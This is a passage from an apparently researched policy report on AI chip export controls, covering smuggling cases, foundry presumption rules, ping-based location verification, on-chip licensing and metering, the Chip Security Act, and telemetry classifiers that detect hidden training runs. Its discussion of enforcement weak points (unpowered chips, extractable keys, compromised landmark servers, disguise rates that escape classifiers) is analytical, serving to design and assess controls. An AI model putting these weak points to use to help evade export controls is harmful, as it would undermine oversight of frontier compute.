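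The other cases vary widely in size. A plea deal in the Hao Global case indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. The Janford Realtor case, brought in November 2025, involved 400 older A100 chips, equal to about 126 H100s. In September 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people over exports of Nvidia's B300 chip. On 1 October 2026, Greg Lui, a Californian business owner, appeared in court on charges of smuggling more than $300 million of servers in 2023 and 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*.

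| Case | Scale | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers | About $2.5 billion alleged; $510 million specifically traced to China | One guilty plea, one defendant who denies the charges, one fugitive |
| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | Plea deal |
| Lui | More than $300 million of servers alleged | Charges only |
| Taiwanese B300 case | Nine defendants | Indictments only |
| Megaspeed | About 50,000 chips unaccounted for | Criminal investigation; no disclosed charges |

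Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the most uncertain case and one of the largest. Epoch AI cites press reports that the company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips after its founding in 2023, while Nvidia's inventory of its sites found the equivalent of about 86,000. The difference does not show where the other 50,000 chips are, so Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

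The investigation has moved slowly. US officials began it in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month US and Singaporean officers inspected the company. Mint's *US began investigating Singaporean company Megaspeed in 2024* reports that the authorities have not disclosed any charges or established that diversion took place. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, according to Business Standard's *Explained*.

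In late November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, which names organisations that need a licence to receive goods covered by US export rules. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) quotes the department's reason, a "significant risk" of involvement in diversion, and notes that the rule contains no finding that diversion occurred. It is unclear how much the listing adds. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, argues that it will have almost no effect on Nvidia chips because the department left out a designation that extends such listings to foreign-made goods. But Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says that a separate rule already covers advanced chips made abroad, and that officials will now reject Megaspeed's licence applications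 by default.

Nvidia has described known diversion as negligible. That is close to true if "known" means proven in court, since the 1,776 H100s in the Hao Global case are less than 0.01% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling is only about 3% of the world total, so smuggling may matter little to Nvidia's sales. But the chips in that estimate would be roughly a third of China's compute, which is the relevant comparison for judging an export control on China.

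### Customers who misdescribe their chips

A foundry's customer may hide the real buyer or understate what the chip can do. A foundry seems better placed than a chip designer because it deals directly with the company that ordered the chips, but this doesn't rule out such deception. CNAS notes that the United States was investigating TSMC, the dominant foundry, over its role in making AI chips for Huawei, a Chinese company under strict US controls. TSMC had alerted US officials to a possible violation in October 2024. CNAS counts these chips as a separate source of Chinese compute, so the smuggling estimates exclude them.

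The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, explained why a foundry had trouble catching orders for restricted chips. Its 2023 guidance treated an order as suspicious if the chip had more than 50 billion transistors and used high-bandwidth memory, but chips with fewer transistors can still exceed the performance limit. Another company can also package several modest chips into one powerful product after they leave the foundry. Even a foundry that packages the chips may have a contract that stops it from analysing the customer's design, and a chip's performance is hard to work out from a design file. A foundry such as TSMC can therefore have a chip's full design without knowing whether export rules cover it.

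In January 2025 the bureau responded by reversing the burden of proof. The new procedure relied more on facts that a foundry or packager can check:

1. The foundry determines whether the order is for an "applicable advanced logic integrated circuit", a category for processors made with advanced production methods. It knows the production method because it runs the factory.
2. If so, it must presume that the chip belongs to the most strictly controlled class of AI chips, whatever the customer has told it.
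3. The presumption means that the foundry needs a licence to ship the chip anywhere in the world, not only to China.
4. The foundry can overcome the presumption if the designer is on the bureau's approved list, if the designer qualifies as "authorized", or if an approved packaging company attests to the transistor count of the finished product.
5. If none of these applies, the foundry must obtain the licence or decline to ship.

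A powerful chip remains controlled even when the presumption is overcome. An H100 needs a licence for export to China whoever designed it. The bureau trusts an approved designer's classification of a chip because of the designer's record, so the foundry may rely on that classification.

The bureau approved 33 designers at the start, including Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent company and Apple, and 24 packaging companies. A designer not on the list could be authorized only if it had its headquarters in Taiwan or in one of a group of countries that mostly belong to international export control agreements, and had no parent company in China or another country under a US arms embargo. It also had to give the foundry information about itself and its chips, and the foundry reports to the bureau every quarter. The foundry must complete a questionnaire on each authorized designer and investigate any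 unresolved warning sign before going ahead.

Authorization was meant to be temporary. From April 2026, a designer would also have had to apply for approved status, and its authorization would have lapsed 180 days after it applied. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) postponed the April deadline shortly before it arrived.

The bureau's reason for placing these duties on foundries closely matches premise 1. Only a few foundries can make such chips, so a few reports can cover a much larger number of designers and packagers. Mansur's monitoring term describes this saving.

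On 19 November 2026 a further rule tightened the presumption. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, foundries and packagers now have fewer ways to overcome it for designers that are neither approved nor authorized. Which ways remain depends on where the designer or its ultimate parent is based. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), another law firm's analysis, notes that a company in Israel cannot qualify as authorized, so Israeli designers of advanced chips face immediate disruption unless they already have approved status.

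In the earlier model's terms, the presumption lowers e, the share of prohibited use that escapes, and raises r, the share of permitted use the control blocks. The foundry learns more about who designed the chip, which was the key fact in the Huawei investigation, but still learns nothing about what the chip will eventually run.

### Lithography, foundries and finished chips compared

None of the estimates or prosecutions described here involves an EUV lithography machine reaching a prohibited buyer. This is weak evidence by itself, because an undetected case would leave no record. But such a case would be hard to conceal, since ASML sells its machines to a few very large companies.

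| Layer | Sellers | Owners after the first sale | Observed leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | One | Usually none, because the fab keeps the machine | No case among those described here |
| Leading-edge fabrication | One dominant, plus a few others | A designer, then all the later owners of the chip | TSMC's production for Huawei, under US investigation |
| Finished AI chips | Six main designers, with Nvidia far ahead | Often a server maker, a distributor and an operator, sometimes further resellers | Probably hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents through 2025 |

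The number of sellers explains little of this difference. Most of the smuggled chips in the known cases come from a single designer, Nvidia. The number of times the product changes hands varies most from one row to the next. The claim that robustness is a property of the layer, and weakens once the product is resold, therefore looks right for lithography machines and finished chips. It needs a qualification for foundries, where leakage can begin with the first customer.

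Resale is a problem inside the United States too. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies based in the United States leased or resold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia. The November 2026 rule responds to resale by requiring licences for shipments to five more countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil), with an exception for certain US-owned buyers. Holland & Knight add that it also covers the United Arab Emirates, with a separate exception. Regulators must then deal with more buyers in more places, so controlling finished chips upstream begins to require the kind of monitoring that a downstream control does.

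### Whether leakage means the control has failed

Critics can reasonably ask what a control achieves if a third of the target's compute arrives despite it. Defenders usually reply that no export control stops everything, and that a control should be judged by how much it raises costs for the buyer, delays them and limits the scale of what they can build.

The evidence on the cost of evasion is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and in one reported deal, servers worth about $50 million sold for $103 million. But CNAS cites a September 2024 Financial Times report that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Several Chinese resellers and start-ups also told reporters that controlled chips were easy to get. Chips that are expensive to buy are not necessarily expensive to rent, but the reports of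 low rental prices and easy access are hard to reconcile with severe scarcity at that time.

CNAS found that only two of the 22 notable AI models built exclusively in China by 2025 were trained on Chinese chips. Chinese developers evidently preferred foreign chips, which suggests that losing access to them would hurt. The finding does not show how much the controls slowed anyone down, because developers still obtained chips for the other 20 models, including through legal purchase. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for tighter controls, claims that the head of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek has called the controls the biggest barrier to Chinese progress.

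Scale is the strongest part of the reply, but quantifying it requires knowing how much compute China would have bought without the controls. If Chinese buyers would have bought 5 million H100-equivalents, about what Google held at the end of 2025, then 660,000 smuggled units amount to an escape rate of 13%. If they would have bought 2 million, the rate is 33%. In the earlier example with H = 10B, upstream placement is better when the prohibited share exceeds 7% in the first case and 14% in the second. A control that aims to deny compute to a country prohibits a share of the target's use far above either figure, so the chip control would still be better than the downstream alternative in that example, even at the higher escape rate.

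The usefulness of smuggled chips for frontier training also depends on how many end up in one place. Some dealers described orders of 200 or 300 chips, too few for a frontier training run, but the Super Micro allegations involve much larger quantities. If 100,000 H100-equivalents ended up in one data centre, they could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days at peak speed. Neither the estimates nor the indictments show whether anyone has assembled smuggled chips on that scale.

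Smuggling also depends on how strict the controls are. In April 2025 the United States began requiring licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of AI chips entered China illegally between then and July, when Washington relented. Demand on the grey market then appeared to fall, until China restricted H20 imports. Looser rules make some smuggling unnecessary, so a fall in smuggling does not always mean that enforcement has improved. The same is true of any fall after January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips sold to China.

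Spending on enforcement has been small compared with the smuggling trade. CNAS calculates that smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the bureau's annual budget for export control enforcement was $55 million. The White House had requested $313 million for the whole bureau, up from $191 million. CNAS also recommends a duty to notify the government when controlled chips change owner, rewards for whistleblowers, and software that lets owners prove that their chips are not in China. Late detection is still useful because catching a repeat offender exposes earlier shipments, but it does not bring the chips back. The conduct alleged in the Super Micro case began around October 2023, more than two years before the charges.

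Even when a strict chokepoint does not leak, it rewards anyone who can build a substitute. Chinese officials say that the controls have strengthened their domestic industry, although Tom's Hardware reports that demand for Nvidia chips in China remains very high. Huawei shipped 132,000 H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, slightly more than the roughly 120,000 that Epoch AI's median estimate implies were smuggled in during an average quarter of that year. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's estimate of Huawei's output, 200,000 AI chips a year, is old. Domestic production can keep growing without smuggling, and tighter enforcement against smuggling makes it more profitable. None of the estimates cited here shows how much of this growth the controls caused.

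## Location checks and other controls built into chips

Several proposals would build a check into the chip that still works after the first sale, which would reduce leakage through resale. Premise 3 of the trade-off argument says that upstream firms cannot see who uses the chips or what the chips run. If these checks work, that premise holds only because of how companies build and sell chips today.

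Researchers call these controls hardware-enabled mechanisms, although some of them need only new software. The simplest would verify a chip's approximate location, and the most ambitious would add a second processor to inspect everything the first one does.

### How a chip can show where it is

The main method is delay-based location verification, often called ping-based verification. Because no signal travels faster than light, a chip that answers a message quickly must be close to the sender. An early proposal, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggested that regulators could use the results to find missing chips and decide where to investigate.

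Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the two things it needs. One is a network of "landmark" servers, which are trusted machines at known locations. The other is a secret cryptographic key inside each chip, which advanced AI chips already have and which lets a chip prove its identity. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark server sends the chip a challenge, which is a new random number, and starts a timer.
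2. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the result. Nobody can prepare the reply in advance, because the number is different every time.
3. The server stops the timer and checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied and not some other machine.
4. The server converts the round-trip time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go there and back, so for a round trip of T milliseconds:

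maximum distance = (200 × T) / 2 = 100 × T km

A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within about 1,000 km of the server. The true distance is nearly always shorter, because cables don't run in straight lines and the chip takes time to sign its reply. The figure assumes the signal travels through fibre all the way. Signals through air travel at almost the full speed of light, so a cautious regulator would use 1,500 km.

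If the server is in Singapore, a 10-millisecond reply rules out Hainan, China's southernmost large island, on either assumption, because it is nearly 2,000 km away. The chip could still be outside Singapore, because much of Malaysia and Indonesia lies within the same circle. The same reply to a server in Bangkok would not rule out China, because the Chinese border is only a little over 800 km away. The regulator would need a faster reply, or replies to several servers whose circles overlap in a smaller area.

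In *The Chip Security Act*, the Foundation for American Innovation puts the median accuracy of such methods at about 60 miles (just under 100 km) and considers that enough to identify the country almost every time. The foundation supports legislation to require location checks. A median gives little information about the worst cases, which matter most near a border.

A fast reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow reply proves little, because the chip may be in the wrong country or the network may be busy. A regulator can therefore use the method to clear chips, but has to treat a slow or missing reply as a reason to investigate, not as proof of smuggling.

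Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* lists other ways to locate a chip, such as satellite positioning and geofencing, which limits what a chip can do outside set boundaries. Satellite positioning needs a receiver, so a software update could not add it to chips that lack one.

### Cost, existing chips and blind spots

Avellar and Grunewald identify location verification as one of the checks that the United States could introduce within about a year. They rate its likely effectiveness as high and its maturity as "novel", meaning that nobody yet uses it to verify export controls but existing technology would suffice. They report estimates of under $1 million to develop the firmware (the built-in software that runs a device) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmark servers. The highest figure is less than a tenth of the $140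 million that CNAS calculated smugglers had made from three cases.

The method could probably work on many chips Nvidia has already sold. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that a standard firmware update would be enough, and a small team has demonstrated the method on the H100. Avellar and Grunewald call that prototype rudimentary and say Nvidia's own version will reportedly appear first on its later Blackwell chips.

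However, an owner has to accept the update and let the chip contact a server. A buyer of smuggled chips has no reason to do either, so those chips will not respond. The missing responses are useful only if someone has a list of the chips that should respond, with the last known buyer of each. Avellar and Grunewald recommend a central registry for this reason.

A chip in a warehouse or on a ship has no power and cannot reply to location checks, so diversion before installation stays hidden until the chip fails to appear. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* points out that someone with physical access may be able to extract a chip's secret key. It proposes identifying each chip by its physical quirks instead, and its method re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. Anyone who took control of a landmark server could also falsify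 its measurements.

Avellar and Grunewald still think an imperfect check is worthwhile if it makes evasion harder. They suggest using location replies as a first line of detection and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. The two methods have different weaknesses. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived inspectors with non-working servers, which cannot sign a reply.

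The largest benefit of location checks may be earlier detection. The alleged Super Micro conduct began about 29 months before the charges. If a scheme moves chips at a steady rate and stops when investigators notice it, finding it after three months instead of 29 would prevent about 90% of the diversion. This estimate is optimistic because installation takes time and investigators must follow up each alert, but an imperfect check could still reduce leakage substantially.

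### Offline licensing

A location check only reports where a chip is, but with offline licensing the chip itself would enforce a limit on its use. It would run at full speed only while it held a valid licence, a signed digital message permitting a certain amount of use. Once that was used up, the chip would stop or slow down until the owner obtained another licence. The chip would not need a permanent network connection, because the owner could fetch the licence separately and load it.

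*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a review of 20 proposed mechanisms, describes a design by the researcher Petrie that works roughly as follows. The chip generates a random number for each licence, so an old licence cannot be reused. Thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip check the licence's signature and count down its allowance as the chip computes. Each block controls an essential part of the chip's logic. A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion.

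Licensing would make a smuggled chip worth much less. A buyer of a smuggled H100 today can expect it to run for years. If the chip needed a new licence every few months, the buyer would have to keep deceiving the licensing body about who held it. The licensing body would learn who applied, for how many chips and for how much compute. It would not learn where the chips were unless it also required a location check, and it would not learn what they were used for.

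Petrie's version needs new circuits and cannot reach chips already in use. A version in firmware might, but would be easier to defeat.

### Metering and guarantee processors

On-chip metering would count the operations a chip performs. The H100 already has counters for operations, memory accesses, power and the traffic between neighbouring chips. Ansari considers adapting these counters the cheapest option, but also the weakest against a dishonest owner, because engineers designed them for debugging and not to resist tampering. A more secure meter would need new hardware.

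A chip's meter would count only that chip's operations, so even an accurate one could not measure the size of a training run on its own. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP, divided evenly among 20,000 H100s, needs 5 × 10²¹ from each chip, which takes about 29 days at peak 8-bit speed. A chip that answered users' requests at that speed for 29 days would show the same count. To identify the run, a regulator would have to know which chips had worked together and add up their counts.

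In a design by Petrie and colleagues that Ansari reviews, a separate "guarantee processor" shares a tamper-resistant enclosure with the AI chip and monitors every instruction and data transfer into and out of that chip. It could therefore record which other chips the AI chip exchanged data with, which would indicate the size of the cluster. It could also add up a run's operations without counting any of them twice. One enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of blocks spread over a chip, but it is also a single point of failure. Ansari notes that the published research has not yet addressed how much the chip would slow down if all its traffic were checked.

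A processor with access to the instructions might also be used to identify the type of work, but the best available evidence comes from data centres rather than from such a processor. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures, using signals such as power draw and memory traffic. Nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on deliberately disguised workloads.

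A classifier with 95% accuracy can also produce mostly false alerts when its target is rare. If 20 of 1,000 jobs are training runs, and the classifier is right 95% of the time on both kinds of job, it would correctly flag 19 training runs and wrongly flag 49 other jobs. Nearly three-quarters of its alerts would be false.

Ansari rates on-chip metering, including the guarantee processor, as "requires R&D", the third of four levels of readiness. This level means the idea is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by four years for widespread deployment. Counting from the review's publication in April 2026, widespread deployment would come between late 2031 and 2034.

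Older chips without the new hardware may matter less than this suggests. If sales of compute keep growing about 2.5 times a year, the chips sold before any given date will make up about 40% of all compute sold up to one year later, and 16% after two years. A feature added to every new chip would therefore cover most compute fairly soon, if growth continued and all the large designers took part.

| Feature | Context it recovers | Readiness | Chips already sold |
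|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | Place, usually at country level; number of chips that reply from there | About one year, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Probably, if the owner accepts a firmware update |
| Offline licensing | Applicant, number of chips and permitted compute | Needs research in its secure form | Only in a weaker form, in firmware |
| Metering with existing counters | Amount of compute; traffic between chips | Counters exist, but without protection against tampering | Partly |
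| Metering with new circuits | Amount of compute | "Requires R&D", according to Ansari | No |
| Guarantee processor | Amount of compute, cluster size and perhaps type of workload | "Requires R&D", according to Ansari | No |

### The Chip Security Act

Of the controls built into chips, only location verification is close to becoming a legal requirement in the United States. The original bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require it on covered chips. Its House sponsors included Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025).

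The revision delayed the bill's requirements and loosened them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post whose writer disclaims any legal expertise, compares the two versions and finds that the main deadline grew from 180 days to a year. Stronger mechanisms might not become mandatory until about four years after enactment. Rehman also objects that the bill allows "periodic" inspections instead of requiring random ones, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

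A later text shows what the duty might look like in practice. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered the Act in June as an addition to the annual defence bill. The Commerce Department could accept any of four kinds of mechanism:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements from a US-headquartered company, or another entity the department trusts, that it can account for all the chips under its control
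- ping-based location verification
- another method that shows with "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip illegally

A US cloud company with data centres abroad could probably use the second option and never send a ping, so the Act would not necessarily put location checks in every exported chip. The information would often come from the operator's own records.

The June text gives the department no power to require a kill switch, geofencing or physical changes to hardware for location verification, and it leaves out chips inside the United States. It does not bind a manufacturer such as TSMC unless that company also designs the chip. The department could waive the requirements if they placed an undue burden on US competitiveness, among other conditions.

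The duty to report suspicious failures also changed. The March text that Rehman quotes said the final rule "includes" such a duty, while the June text said it "may include" one. A Reuters summary published in December by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, still described a duty on chipmakers to notify the government if they suspected diversion. It is unclear which wording negotiators chose.

The bill has since come close to passing. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to China* that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, approved including it in the final defence bill. This was the last approval the sponsors needed from congressional leaders. Congress had not yet voted on the package, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. If the package becomes law that month, the one-year deadline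 will fall in December 2027.

### What Nvidia can do and what it now requires

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this" but never put it in writing, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, so the claim rests on the word of Foster, who supports the bill.

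Other evidence supports Foster's account. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes Nvidia as saying that software-based location verification is "technically feasible to develop". The fund also complains of a catch-22, because trade associations want proof that the technology works at global scale before any law requires companies to deploy it at that scale. It is still fair to call the technology untested across millions of chips, some with uncooperative owners, but the claim that it is infeasible is much harder to defend.

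Nvidia has since started to do something similar. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, an optional tool that lets customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the tool, so that Nvidia could verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits. It also promised to check sites after delivery, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The announcement came three days before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to senators about diverted chips.

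Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small fraction of what Nvidia ships in a quarter. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* also notes that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalty customers would face. The policy applies to neoclouds, so it might have caught a discrepancy like Megaspeed's sooner, but it would do less about chips that pass through several resellers.

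The law may help explain why Nvidia did not do this sooner. Avellar and Grunewald explain that Nvidia and server makers are generally not responsible for chips that others resell, unless they have "knowledge" that the reseller intends to divert them. A tracking system would give them such knowledge and potentially make them liable. The government's guidance does forbid exporters to "self-blind" by avoiding information, but declining to build a new source of information is a less obvious breach. Premise 3 is thus partly a result of the law's incentives, much as Zittrain found with online services that chose not to screen messages.

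### Objections and replies

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, raised most of the objections soon after the bill appeared. One is that location features would create a security weakness, because attackers could manipulate them or use them to find sensitive sites. This objection applies more to satellite receivers and beacons than to the delay method, which reveals a distance rather than an address. The June text does not let the Commerce Department require anything that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that sites with no outside network connection could use audits. The central records remain a risk, since a breach could reveal the holders and locations of a large share of the world's advanced chips.

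Those records also raise a privacy problem. Lehdonvirta and colleagues found that cloud companies keep such figures secret. The June text would allow the Commerce Department to record the location and current end user of every covered chip abroad. Supporters reply that companies would prove where their chips are, so the government would not track the chips directly. This is only partly reassuring, because the government could still end up with the information. A better reply is that some operators already accept similar duties. Avellar and Grunewald note that foreign data centres in a US programme for approved buyers must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

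Foreign buyers may worry less about location checks than about what comes next, since a government that can locate a chip might later want to disable it. The limits on kill switches and geofencing address this worry only for the present bill. In an early proposal, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy envisaged that regulators might eventually lock or slow down chips in restricted places. Foster also plans a bill that would require a chip to verify its licence before it could connect, and Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* described his earlier plan to stop unlicensed chips from starting up. CSIS observes that the Chip Security Act only defers more invasive measures until after a feasibility study. Buyers therefore have reason to be suspicious. They have few alternatives for now, since Huawei shipped less than a twentieth as much compute as Nvidia in the last quarter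 of 2025, but their incentive to find others would grow.

Hoefer objects that honest firms would pay for compliance while smugglers carried on. The direct cost looks small on Avellar and Grunewald's figures. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus chips* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a US research centre, found the ping-based option the cheapest of those in the bill. False alarms could cost more. If a million chips had to reply each month and 0.5% failed for ordinary reasons, such as repairs or network faults, companies would have to explain 5,000 chips a month. The June text allows reasonable time to check or repair a mechanism before anyone must report a failure.

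Hoefer's most important objection is that location means little without context. A GPU in Singapore might be running cloud services for a US company, or it might be part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. Replies about accuracy and cost do not answer this objection. The best reply is that a ban on exports to a particular country is a rule about place, so an enforcer mostly needs to know where the chip is.

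### How much of the trade-off disappears

Knowing more about where chips are could reduce the earlier model's e_u, the share of prohibited use that escapes an upstream control, by exposing diversion sooner. It might also reduce r_u, the share of permitted use that the control blocks, because a government could allow exports to more countries if it could check that the chips stayed there. The June text asks the Commerce Department to recommend such relaxations.

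In the example with H = 10B, suppose that location checks cut r_u from 30% to 15% and left everything else unchanged. Upstream control would then be better when 4p > 0.13(1 − p), so the prohibited share of use, p, would have to exceed about 3% instead of 6.5%. The halving of r_u is an invented figure, and it depends on the government loosening its rules once it has the information from the checks.

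For location, premise 3 could become largely false within a year or two for chips whose designers are subject to US law. For the amount of compute and the size of a cluster, that would probably take until the 2030s and depend on hardware that nobody has yet demonstrated.

A chip does not contain the facts needed to determine the purpose of a computation. Two clusters in Singapore might train similar models, one for a hospital group and the other for a sanctioned laboratory that rented the machines through a subsidiary. Both would pass the location check, and their meters could show the same totals. A guarantee processor might report that both were training large models. Someone would still have to find out who the customers were and how they intended to use the results.

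## What cloud and data-centre operators can see, and how customers avoid them

Cloud companies and data-centre operators are the first firms in the supply chain to deal with chips in use. They can see a good deal about the size of a customer's work but little about its purpose, so premise 4 of the trade-off argument, that operators can see who uses the chips and what the chips run, is only partly true. Premise 5, that there are many operators and a customer turned away by one will go to another, is also only partly true, because finding another supplier is much easier for a small job than for a very large one.

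### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues use the term "compute provider" for any company that supplies computing on a large scale, even if it supplies only its own staff. They give it four roles:

- **Securer.** The provider stops intruders from copying a customer's trained model.
- **Record keeper.** The provider logs how many chips each customer used and for how long, so that investigators can trace who was responsible after an incident.
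- **Verifier.** A customer claims to have trained several small models and not one large one, and the provider checks the claim against its own usage data.
- **Enforcer.** The provider withholds the chips for a training run above a legal threshold until the developer proves that it has notified the government.

Record keeping is the easiest of these, because providers already keep records to bill customers and detect fraud. Closing an account is also easy. Providers cannot currently block one particular model while leaving the rest of the account open, because they would have to look at the customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues think that good security practice by both provider and customer would stop most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not a state-backed hacking group.

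### What an operator sees without reading customer data

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers and studied the privacy policies of several. The table summarises what they found.

| Information | Examples | What it shows | Can the customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Who the customer claims to be | Yes, much of it |
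| Billing records | Type and number of chips, hours of use | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly or not at all |
| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Probably the type of work | Only by changing the work itself, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | How busy the chips and their memory are | The type of work, in more detail | Only by changing the work itself, probably at a cost in speed |
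| Contents of the work | Code, data, training settings | What the model is and what it learned from | Providers do not normally collect this |

Billing records are more useful than they look. They allow what Heim and colleagues call compute accounting, which sets an upper limit on a customer's work:

maximum FLOP = number of chips × peak speed × seconds rented

A customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 30 days can perform at most about 5.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. This customer could do only about a twentieth of that, so the provider can rule out a reportable run without knowing anything about the work. Reaching 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would take at least 6,500 H100s. A customer with more chips than that might still be running many small jobs, so the provider needs some way to tell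 what kind of work it is.

Identity is the weakest part of the record, since a customer can lie about it. But few customers rent on this scale, so a provider could feasibly investigate each one. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers borrow the "enhanced due diligence" that banks apply to higher-risk clients, which can include commissioning an intelligence report on whoever ultimately owns the customer.

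These records leave out a model's purpose, training data and safety tests, which matters for some rules but not others. For example, the 2023 order had a special reporting requirement for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and a provider could not check compliance with it from bills and power draw. "Confidential computing" might eventually fill this gap by having a protected part of the machine confirm one fact about the work, such as the type of data, without revealing the rest. Heim and colleagues say this needs more development.

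### Telling training from inference

Running a trained model requires only a forward pass, in which the model processes data to produce an output. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's internal numbers should change, and an update that changes them. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as running the model on the same amount of text.

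Large training runs also make the whole installation's power draw rise and fall about once a second, as thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results. Inference has no such regular cycle, because users' requests arrive and finish at different times.

Several research teams tested in 2026 whether these differences are enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time across nine types of GPU, and it wrongly flagged 3.06% of samples that were not training. They then tried to disguise training as other work. The classifier caught only 43 to 87% of the hardest disguises when it had not seen that kind before. It caught at least 99.6% of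 disguised runs that used several chips, the more relevant case for frontier models.

Software on the operator's own machines produces those readings, so an outside regulator can't trust them without checking. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100. Using five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data.

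Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used the same kind of probe differently. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the inspector records the current during that work. A monitor later flags any current that looks different from the recording, so nobody has to predict how a dishonest operator would disguise training. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the training samples, disguised or not, and caught all 188 short bursts of training hidden inside declared inference, with a median delay of three seconds.

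Putting a probe on every chip would be a large undertaking, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for the training rhythm at a single power meter for the whole facility. The meter would need to take at least two readings a second.

| Test | Measurement | Evidence | Main result | Hardest disguised cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Chips' own readings | 1,404 runs, nine types of GPU | 98.2% accuracy, 3.06% false positives | 43–87% caught |
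| Gargiulo and Kulp | Outside probe on one chip | 1,610 recordings, one H200 | 97% accuracy | 48–88% caught, or at least 98% with an added rule |
| Kimpson | Outside probe, compared with declared work | 23.4 hours, one H200 | 0.1–0.6% false positives | At least 99.9% caught |
| Kimpson and colleagues | One meter for the facility | Simulated data centre | At least 96% caught, 1% false alarms | At least 87% caught over a day |

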